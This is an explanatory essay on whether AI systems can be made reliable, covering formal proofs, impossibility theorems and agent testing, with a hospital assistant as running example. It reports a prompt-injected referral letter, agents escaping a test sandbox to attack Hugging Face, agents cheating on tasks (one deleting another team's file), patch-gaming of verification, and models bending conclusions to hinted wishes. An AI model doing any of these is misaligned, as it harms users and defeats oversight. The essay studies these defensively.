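Let $R$ be the hospital's database, $m$ the model and $\text{screen}_u(m,R)$ everything that user $u$ sees. Write $R\sim_u R'$ if two databases agree on all the records that $u$ may read, though they may differ on the others. The property to prove is

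$$R\sim_u R' \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{screen}_u(m,R)=\text{screen}_u(m,R')\qquad\text{for all } u,\,m,\,R,\,R'.$$

In words, a change to a record that $u$ may not read never changes anything that $u$ sees. Computer scientists call this noninterference.

The proof is by induction on the steps of a session. At the start, the user's screen is the same under both databases. At each step, the copy receives the user's messages and a record that $u$ may read, which are also the same under $R$ and $R'$. Given the same input and random numbers, the model writes the same text, so the screens still match after the step. The proof uses no fact about $m$, so it holds even if an attacker has trained the model to steal records. It also holds if a referral letter contains a hidden instruction to send the record to an outside address, because the copy has no way to send it.

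But the proof uses the same model $m$ with both databases. If the hospital fine-tuned the model on its own notes, the weights depend on the records, so the databases $R$ and $R'$ come with different models and the guarantee fails. This is how the psychiatric notes leaked to the clerk. To keep the guarantee, the hospital has to use a model that was never trained on its records, or limit how much any one record can contribute to the training, as differential privacy does.

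The gate also makes the assistant less useful. The assistant can no longer search the web mid-session, since a query could leak part of a record. It can rank the whole waiting list only for a user who may read every record on it. The theorem covers only the movement of records, so the assistant can still recommend a wrong dose, or a drug that the hidden instruction promotes. If the permission table contains a mistake, the gate will apply it.

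The gate's code may also fail to enforce its rules. To open referral letters, the gate uses software libraries that other people wrote. If one of them has a memory error, an attacker could use a specially made letter to take control of the gate and bypass all three rules. So the hospital also needs proofs about the code that its computers execute, and until recently such proofs were too expensive for nearly everyone.

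### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the start-up Theorem. Compiled code is the list of elementary instructions that a processor carries out. A proof at this level also rules out errors that a compiler introduced when it translated the program from the language it was written in.

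Claude needed specifications before it could prove anything, and the team obtained them from existing fuzzing tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Many open-source projects already have a fuzz harness, a small test program that feeds such inputs to the library, because Google's OSS-Fuzz service uses them. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team turned each harness into a theorem. They compiled the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a simple instruction set. They added standard checks that make the program crash on any invalid use of memory, which might otherwise go unnoticed. Theorem supplied a mathematical description of the processor and of a Linux process. A computer then generated the statement to prove from all of this, with no part written by hand.

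The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program in memory. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Some harnesses also test that a library works correctly, for example that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, and the theorem then covers those tests too.

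Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant whose small central program (the kernel) checked every step. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library. The computer then generated a new statement for the patched version, and Claude tried to prove it. An AI agent could abuse this freedom by rewriting a library so that it does nothing and therefore never crashes. The team therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch.

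The work took a few weeks and produced proofs for 239 entry points (harnesses), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, and that the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions has about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, but 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million, which is much closer to OpenNET's figure.

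Claude found hundreds of bugs in the process, even though OSS-Fuzz had already been testing these libraries. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach. Others were logical errors. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML, a common format for exchanging medical documents. An overflow of this kind could let someone take over the hospital's gate through a referral letter.

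OpenNET also describes two projects with more demanding specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it matches a formal description of the standard interpreter. The team still needed ordinary tests to find out how well the verified interpreter matched the real one. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The disagreements were known edge cases.

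Anthropic states several limits. The proofs cover only programs that run as a single thread, contain all their libraries in one file and have a fixed memory budget. They do not cover faulty hardware. Most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different standard library at run time, so the theorems do not strictly apply to the copies in use. Claude could not prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for them so that others can try. Where a proof needed a patch, it does not cover the unpatched version, which a hospital may still have installed.

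Others soon began similar work on x86 processors. On 30 October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete x86 program, from a project that had started only in mid-September. The work is difficult partly because the code can be much longer. One routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version, which is optimised for speed. The x86 theorem assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash during start-up.

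Lim and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to the choice of theorem. A fuzz harness typically calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so a proof about the harness covers only that way of using the library. In a small example they built, the harness opens an input of any length, reads up to 64 bytes from it once and closes it. The proof succeeds for every input up to 64 megabytes, but a program that legitimately reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte input runs 16 bytes past the end of the input's memory. They have released harnesses for 29 libraries that allow every legitimate order of calls. Proofs about these harnesses are harder because the sequences of calls can be arbitrarily long. The hospital's gate would need a guarantee of this broader sort, or one for the exact calls it makes.

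### The old objection about cost

For decades, the standard objection to formal verification was that it took too much work. The usual example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which Lim and colleagues report took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. With ten years of expert work needed for each year of programming, verification was worthwhile only for a few critical components, and guaranteed safe AI, which needs proofs about much larger systems, seemed impractical. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues still conceded that such proofs were often hard to produce even for relatively simple programs, and hoped that automated theorem proving would help.

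Writing proofs is a good task for AI because nobody has to trust a proof's author. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense in a proof, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again. An AI-written program or an AI's review of one has no such safeguard. Using AI also shifts spending from scarce experts to computing time, and people don't have to read the proofs. A supplier could have a machine redo the proof after every update, which makes verification practical for software that changes every month.

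Events since then have mostly confirmed Kleppmann's forecast that AI would bring verification into general use. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. In November, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove that the unmodified code of the messaging app Signal's library has the main security properties its protocol promises (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026), including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. The hospital's rule about records is also a confidentiality property, so this is better evidence for the gate than a proof that nothing crashes.

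A computer checked the Signal proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but people still have to trust the specifications and processor description they depend on. These take up about 26,000 lines, which is a lot for a person to read, and an error in them could make the theorem worthless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specification and modelling. Computing time also costs money, and Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs among the things that must still come down.

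The objection that guaranteed safe AI takes too much work is now much weaker when the proof is about software. It has weakened less when the specification is about patients, because although an AI can write a world model of a hospital ward as easily as it can write a proof, no checker exists to compare that model with the actual ward.

### What specialists expect

The best available ranking of research priorities, the *Expert Survey* (2025) by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), placed practical evaluation and monitoring above theoretical work. The institute asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, meaning how likely work on an area is to make progress. It measured each area's promise by multiplying the two scores, for a maximum of 25. The top-ranked area was forecasting what AI systems will be able to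 do, and six of the top ten were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

Each specialist rated only some of the areas, so each area's score reflects fewer than 53 opinions. The survey also took place before the proofs of 2026, which bear directly on tractability. An area with an importance of 5 and a tractability of 2 scores 10. If proofs became easier to produce and raised its tractability to 4, it would score 20 with its importance unchanged.

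## The case that theorems rule full reliability out

The machine-checked proofs of 2026 each concern one program. No general method can determine, for every AI system and every safety requirement, whether the system meets the requirement, for reasons that logicians discovered in the 1930s. Some researchers conclude that nobody can make AI fully reliable. Newer theorems show that digital computers cannot compute some neural networks that provably exist, and that an AI system that is always accurate and fully trusted must fail at some problems that people can solve. Narrower impossibility theorems concern false answers, conflicting fairness criteria and methods of explanation.

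### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936, in slightly different terms, that the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it correctly in every case. Suppose an algorithm $H$ could. Then someone could write a program $D$ that takes the code of any program $P$ and uses $H$ to check whether $P$ stops when given its own code. $D$ then does the opposite, running forever if $H$ outputs "stops" and stopping if $H$ outputs "runs forever". $H$ is therefore wrong about whether $D$ stops when given its own code.

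Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Take the property "recommends an overdose for at least one patient". A program that never stops lacks it, because it never recommends anything. Let $Q$ be a program that has it. To find out whether $P$ stops on input $x$, write a new program $W$:

$$W(z):\quad \text{run } P \text{ on } x \text{ and ignore the result, then run } Q \text{ on } z.$$

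If $P$ stops on $x$, then $W$ behaves exactly like $Q$ and recommends an overdose. If $P$ runs forever, $W$ never reaches $Q$ and recommends nothing. A checker that could always detect overdoses would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument works for any other property of this kind. If a program that never stops has the property, the argument applies to the property's negation instead.

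Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, replace $Q$ with a program that harms people. A method that could always tell whether an AI will do harm would then also solve the halting problem. They conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because it would require simulating an AI that can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

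Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, describe the same obstacle by the logical form of the claim. Let $\text{Viol}(P,x,s)$ mean that program $P$, given input $x$, has broken a safety rule within $s$ steps. Anyone can check this for particular values by running the program for $s$ steps. The two claims of interest are

$$\text{unsafe: }\;\exists x\,\exists s\;\text{Viol}(P,x,s), \qquad\quad \text{safe: }\;\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\text{Viol}(P,x,s).$$

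One successful attack proves that $P$ is unsafe, because this is a claim that something exists, which logicians call a Σ₁ statement. The claim that $P$ is safe covers every input and every number of steps, so it is a Π₁ statement and no finite list of passed tests can prove it. The claim that a theorem has a proof is also Σ₁, so an AI that searches for proofs can show that it has succeeded, whereas an AI that searches for security holes and finds none has shown very little about safety.

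Kang and Kim also prove that a cleverer search does not remove the obstacle. Suppose a tester uses some computable method to propose inputs for each program, and reports "no violation found" after a number of failed attempts that it can calculate in advance. It will pass infinitely many unsafe programs. If it passed only finitely many, they could be listed in a table, and the tester and table could be combined to classify every program correctly, which is impossible by Turing's theorem. This holds even if the tester is a model trained on every attack ever recorded. However, the proof does not show that any of these unsafe programs is one a hospital would install.

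### What undecidability leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that judges all programs. People can still prove that one particular program is safe, and Kang and Kim call it a misreading to think otherwise. The usual proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds when the program starts, stays true after every possible step and rules out a violation. Each part of the proof concerns one state or one step, and together the parts cover every run. The proof about the hospital's gate used the invariant "the user's screen is the same under both databases".

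The gate also shows that containing an AI does not require predicting what it will do, since the gate's proof held for every possible model, including a malicious one. Its guarantee is weaker than the total containment that Alfonseca and colleagues consider, because an answer on a doctor's screen can still do harm. Kang and Kim add that a barrier works only if every way out passes through it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment that the company had tested but nobody had proved was closed. They got out through the one component with limited internet access, a service for fetching software packages, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

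Another way around Rice's theorem is to let the checker answer "don't know". Suppose the hospital allows its assistant to write small programs that analyse laboratory results. No checker can correctly sort all such programs into safe and unsafe, but one can accept only those it can prove safe and reject the rest. It will reject some harmless programs, which reduces usefulness but not safety. Programmers have accepted this trade-off for decades. Compilers for many languages reject any program whose data types they cannot verify, even if it would have run without error.

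Undecidability does leave some doubt about every proof. A proof of safety is only as reliable as the logical system it uses, and that system must at least be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For Π₁ statements, consistency is also enough. If a system proved that an unsafe program was safe, it could also prove the opposite by following the program's steps to a violation, and so would contradict itself. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so absolute certainty is out of reach. The same doubt applies to all of mathematics, and for a hospital it is far smaller than the doubt about whether the permission table is right.

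### Finite machines and the cost of checking

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, but a fixed model with a limited input and finite numerical precision is a finite object. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and its inputs are at most 1,000 tokens long, it has about $10^{5000}$ possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all. Every question about its outputs of limited length is therefore decidable.

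Kang and Kim accept that Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to a real machine, since one with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. They reply that this number is practically infinite for a defender because nobody can check so many states. That is true of testing, but Claude's proofs about open-source libraries covered far more inputs than anyone could list, without checking them one at a time. A huge number of states makes it impractical to check each one, but it does not rule out every general method, as undecidability would.

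For neural networks, the obstacle is the computing time such proofs can take. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that for networks with the activation function $\rho(t)=\max\{0,t\}$, known as ReLU, deciding whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. No fast method is known for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

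A short version of the argument starts from a standard NP-complete puzzle. There are $n$ statements, each true or false, and $m$ conditions such as "statement 1 is true, or statement 2 is false, or statement 5 is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions. Represent statement $i$ by a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For condition $j$, let $s_j(x)$ be the sum of its parts, with $x_i$ for "statement $i$ is true" and $1-x_i$ for "statement $i$ is false". Now consider the output

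$$z(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min\{1,s_j(x)\}\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{x_i,\,1-x_i\}.$$

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons computes $z$ exactly, because $\min\{1,s\}=1-\rho(1-s)$ and $\min\{x,1-x\}=x-\rho(2x-1)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The first sum is at most $m$. The second sum is never negative, and it is zero only if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The output therefore reaches $m$ if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who can quickly decide whether such a network's output always stays below $m$ can quickly solve the puzzle.

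Verification can take a long time because there may be many cases to check. Once we know for every neuron whether $\rho$ passes its value on or replaces it with zero, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly determine whether a linear function can reach a forbidden value. But $k$ neurons allow up to $2^k$ combinations, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues still proved properties of networks of that size, built to prevent aircraft collisions, because their method could discard most combinations without examining them. NP-completeness describes the hardest networks of each size, so a particular network may be much easier to verify.

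Proofs about the weights of a large language model remain infeasible because they take too much computation, but better methods, or networks designed for easier proofs, can reduce the amount needed.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

A second group of theorems concerns continuous quantities, which computers can only approximate. The main example is image reconstruction. An MRI scanner takes $m$ measurements $y$ of an image $x$ that consists of $N$ numbers, with $m<N$ to save time. The measurements satisfy $y=Ax+e$, where the matrix $A$ describes the scanner and $e$ is noise. Because many images fit the same measurements, a common approach, called basis pursuit, is to choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

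$$\min_x\;\sum_i |x_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|Ax-y\|\le\eta .$$

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, started from a paradox. Approximation theorems guarantee that accurate, stable networks exist for many tasks of this sort, but training tends to produce unstable ones. Their explanation is that a network can exist without there being any algorithm that finds it. For every whole number $K\ge 3$ and every number $L$, Colbrook and colleagues construct a class of reconstruction problems with the following features:

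- Networks that solve the problems accurately exist, but no training algorithm can produce one that is correct to $K$ digits on the whole class. An algorithm that uses random numbers cannot do so with a probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-1$ digits, but any such algorithm needs arbitrarily many training data.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-2$ digits with only $L$ training data.

"Training data" here unusually includes increasingly precise approximations of $A$ and of the measurements, so needing more data can mean needing more decimal places rather than data from more patients.

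A small example shows how this can happen. The problem is to minimise $|x_1|+|x_2|$ subject to $a_1x_1+a_2x_2=1$, with $a_1$ and $a_2$ close to 1. If $a_1$ is larger, the solution is $(1/a_1,0)$. If $a_2$ is larger, it is $(0,1/a_2)$. An algorithm can read any number of digits of $a_1$ and $a_2$, but it must eventually stop. If both numbers equal 1 and it stops after 20 digits, it would have given the same answer had either number been larger by $10^{-30}$. The correct answers in those two cases are almost exactly $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are about 1.4 apart, so the algorithm's answer misses one of them by about 0.7 or more. Choosing at random doesn't help much, because no answer is close to both solutions, so the algorithm gets close to at least one of them no more than half the time. If the two numbers are never exactly equal, an algorithm can succeed by reading until it finds a difference,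 but nobody can say in advance how many digits that will take.

The algorithm lacks information about its input, and more computing power cannot supply it. The paper's preprint, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, points out that the barrier would remain even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. The problems in the theorem are also well-conditioned by standard measures, so they give none of the usual signs that a problem is numerically delicate.

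Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* reports an experiment with two kinds of network and 8,000 samples. On a class built for $K=3$, the errors were about 0.0030 and 0.0026, so the networks were accurate to two digits but not three. Making the inputs about a million times more precise did not change the errors.

How much this matters depends on $K$. Failure at the third digit could be serious, while failure at the tenth would be invisible in a medical image, and the theorem does not determine which applies to a given scanner. Colbrook and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can construct a network with about $n$ layers whose error is at most a constant times $\delta+e^{-n}$, provided that $A$ never makes two very different sparse images (images that a few numbers can describe) look almost alike. Here $\delta$ measures the noise and how far the image is from sparse. MRI typically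 meets conditions of this kind. The University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* expresses the hope that such limits will lead to a theory of what AI can and cannot do, as the work of Gödel and Turing did for mathematics and computing.

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, prove numerical limits on how accurately computers can solve some inverse problems, in which an object is recovered from measurements of it. For basis pursuit with a fixed $\eta$ below 1/4, no computable function stays within 1/4 of an exact solution for all matrices and measurements up to a certain size. For a related method called the lasso, the bound is 1/8. Both bounds apply to every computable method, not only to neural networks. But they concern an algorithm that must handle every matrix of a given shape, whereas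 a hospital's scanner has one particular matrix. Boche and colleagues say that a suitable algorithm may exist for a fixed problem, and that their results do not call the practical success of deep learning into question.

### Why text and rounded numbers escape

Similar difficulties arise when a computer sorts continuous inputs into classes. Suppose the hospital wants to flag every patient whose temperature is 38 °C or more. If a patient's temperature is exactly 38, an algorithm that receives better and better approximations of it can never rule out a value slightly below 38, so it can never safely answer. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, prove that this happens whenever two classes come arbitrarily close to each other. They also show that in such cases no algorithm can reliably flag exactly the inputs a given classifier gets wrong,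 so no system can ask for human help exactly when it would otherwise make a mistake.

Training has the same problem. For any training algorithm that works with real numbers, there is a network whose exact behaviour it cannot recover from examples. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that, for one simple type of shallow network, no algorithm can always find the weights with the lowest loss. These results are less alarming than they sound, because a hospital needs good answers from its assistant, not one exact set of weights. Two networks with very different weights can compute almost the same function, and Boche and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always match the training examples to within any fixed error.

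The same 2024 paper shows that the difficulty largely disappears with quantisation, or rounding to a fixed set of values. If the thermometer displays one decimal place, a program only has to compare the displayed number with 38.0. More generally, every classifier on a bounded set of rounded inputs is computable, because a table could list all the answers. An algorithm can also fit a network with whole-number weights exactly to the training examples.

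Language models read and write tokens from a finite list, and their weights are stored as rounded numbers. The argument from continuous quantities therefore has little force for a hospital assistant that works with text, though it has some force for the software that reconstructs the hospital's MRI images.

However, Boche and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine in general whether rounding has changed the right answer. If a patient's temperature of 37.96 °C is recorded as 38.0, the assistant cannot recover the original value from the record, though a doctor who reads the same thermometer has the same limitation.

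### Would analog hardware help?

Kutyniok and her co-authors suggest that different hardware might avoid these limits. They model it as a Blum–Shub–Smale machine, an imaginary computer that stores real numbers with infinitely many digits and adds, multiplies and compares them exactly. In the example with $a_1$ and $a_2$, it would check which number is larger. The paper on legal requirements by Boche and colleagues uses this machine as an idealised model of analog computing, in which physical quantities such as voltages represent numbers directly. Such a machine can solve basis pursuit for real-valued problems, which no digital computer can do in general. The paper concludes that reliable and transparent solutions to some problems may require hardware that is at least partly analog.

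The advantage depends on exact inputs, and every real scanner delivers approximations. If the machine receives only approximations of $A$ and $y$, the barrier found by Colbrook and colleagues returns, as Boche and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper. Noise inside an analog chip would also make its calculations inexact, and no physical device can compare two voltages that differ by one part in $10^{30}$. Even the ideal machine cannot compute square roots or logarithms exactly, whereas a digital computer can approximate them as closely as anyone wishes.

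Boche and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether anyone can build hardware that matches the model, and that the theoretical benefits may not be achieved in practice. Analog chips may still be worth having because they could use much less energy. The proposed guarantees would avoid a known limit of digital computers, but they depend on an assumption about physics that is almost certainly false.

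### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A checker that may answer "don't know" escapes Rice's theorem. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, show that this freedom has a price. They consider AI systems that either solve a problem or abstain, and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
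- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system has all three properties. The proof adapts Turing's argument. Let $A$ be a system that judges whether programs always stop, and assume for simplicity that $A$ is deterministic and always finishes. Write a program $G$ that runs $A$ on the code of $G$. If $A$ answers "stops", $G$ runs forever, and otherwise $G$ stops at once. An accurate $A$ cannot answer "stops", because $G$ would then run forever. It must therefore answer something else, so $G$ stops. People who trust $A$ may use its accuracy as a premise, so this argument gives them a short proof that $G$ stops, which is a problem $A$ can never solve.

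Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version of this theorem with a time limit, which answers the objection that real computers are finite. For any number of steps $T$, they construct a program that provably does not stop within $T$ steps. The proof is equally short for every $T$, but an accurate $A$ must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost $T$ steps. Another version replaces perfect accuracy with calibration, here meaning that the stated probability is within 0.25 of the true one. For any calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but on which the system abstains.

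The definition of human-level reasoning is so demanding that a single unsolved problem is enough to fail it, and people would fail a similar test. For example, an accurate Dr Smith will never assert the sentence "Dr Smith will never assert this sentence", because asserting it would make it false. Colleagues who trust Dr Smith to be accurate can therefore prove that the sentence is true and assert it themselves. They can do this because the sentence is not about them, not because they reason better than Dr Smith. Similarly, a second AI system that assumes $A$ is accurate can prove that $G$ stops.

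Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They note that retraining $A$ to handle $G$ does not remove the limit, because the improved system has a troublesome program of its own. They do not claim that humans are superior to all machines. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued this from Gödel's theorem, and critics replied that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound either.

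Trust as Panigrahy and Sharan define it is also stronger than what a hospital needs. A hospital that knows its assistant is right 99% of the time does not assume it is never wrong, so the main theorem does not apply. Questions about antibiotic doses also do not refer to the assistant's own answers. The theorem would become relevant if the hospital used the assistant to verify software that itself calls the assistant. Panigrahy and Sharan consider such self-reference plausible as systems become more general. A separate checker can handle the particular case constructed to defeat the assistant, but there will be other cases that the checker cannot handle.

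## The case that reliability comes from testing, engineering and institutions

People depend every day on aircraft, medicines and software that nobody has proved safe. Their makers test them, add backups for parts that may fail, investigate accidents and correct the design. Regulators can withhold approval, and courts can make a manufacturer pay for harm. Supporters of this approach expect the same methods to do more for AI than a theory of learning or a proof about a whole system. They can point to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

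Much of their case rests on the claim that safety is a property of a deployment, not of a model. The hospital's assistant is a moderate risk if a doctor reads every dose it proposes, and a far greater one if the same model controls an infusion pump. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as issuing refunds or changing files. It argues that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to a person who checks its work but unacceptable if it works alone.

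Models also change faster than people can prove theorems about them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, lists five model reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. This pace weakens the case for proofs about a model's weights, but not for proofs about the surrounding software or for a general theory of training.

AI has advanced mostly by experiment. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that theory has predicted so little because large networks have up to trillions of weights, apply many non-linear steps in a row, and learn from messy data that do not fit the assumptions of tractable proofs. Yet Nguyen also argues that reliable technology usually grows out of scientific understanding, and regards AI as an exception. Aircraft designers, for example, had aerodynamics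 as well as test flights and accident reports. History therefore supports testing more strongly than it supports doing without theory.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their reliability framework from aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control. They divide reliability into four dimensions and assess these with twelve measurements designed to be independent of how often an agent succeeds.

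| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost the same |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instructions have a different wording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether successes get higher confidence than failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
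| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

The formula for consistent outcomes shows how this differs from accuracy. If $s_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, the score over $T$ tasks equals

$$1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\,(1-s_t).$$

An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10% scores 1. An agent that succeeds on each task nine times out of ten scores $1-4\times0.9\times0.1=0.64$. Both are right 90% of the time, but a hospital can find out which tasks to give to someone else only if the agent is consistent.

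The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because good results elsewhere could hide rare disasters, but their safety score has a similar weakness. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, counting a minor one as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, and subtract the result from one. An agent that does severe harm in 1% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that does minor harm in 4%.

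The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 problems that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team also reworded every task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

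Reliability rose only slightly with capability. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, with little difference between the three companies. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed on others. Most coped well with broken tools and new data formats, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a problem.

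The newest models showed clearer progress in two areas. They broke rules much less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. But good calibration doesn't always help a user find the errors. An assistant that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. On GAIA, the stated confidence of some of the most recent models separated successes from failures less well than that of earlier models.

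Newer models could still fail less often than older ones, despite these findings. A model whose accuracy falls from 50% to 45% after rewording gets a robustness score of 0.9, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. The second model is far more reliable in the older engineering sense, which is the probability of doing the job without failure. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks and relied on an AI judge to detect violations. Tests can also contain errors. An earlier check had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26. On the full set, many agents had looked overconfident because their correct answers were marked wrong under a faulty answer key.

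Another experiment found that one kind of unreliability can get worse as models improve. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated data on prices before and after a hospital merger, for which the right conclusion was known. The models that were most often right under neutral instructions were often the ones that changed their conclusions most when the instructions hinted at a desired result. A hospital manager who chooses the most accurate model to evaluate a new appointment system may therefore get one that readily changes its conclusion when the instructions hint at what the manager hopes to find.

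### Progress without a general theory

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat, either by appearing to complete a task without doing it properly or by crossing a boundary on the way. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates also varied among Google's models, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

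No theory predicts these rates, so developers whose models have low rates must have achieved them by other methods. Comparing finished models does not show which methods worked, and 25 scenarios cover very little of what an agent might do in a hospital. Still, a buyer who compared these figures before choosing a model could avoid many failures without understanding how any of the networks work.

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much longer record in actual use. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, cites company figures of more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo began with safety drivers in the cars in suburban Phoenix, which has sunny weather and new roads on a grid. It expanded in stages, using data from each stage in the next. Skorburg observes that companies have released language-model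 agents in nearly the opposite way, with wide abilities from the start and reliability far behind.

The hospital could copy Waymo's approach. At first the assistant would propose doses that nobody acts on, and pharmacists would compare them with their own. Then one ward would use it with a pharmacist checking every dose, and other wards would follow only if the results were good.

### The rule of three

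The pharmacist's 3,000 correct answers, which put the error rate below 0.1%, are one case of a general rule. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate $p$ at which such a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

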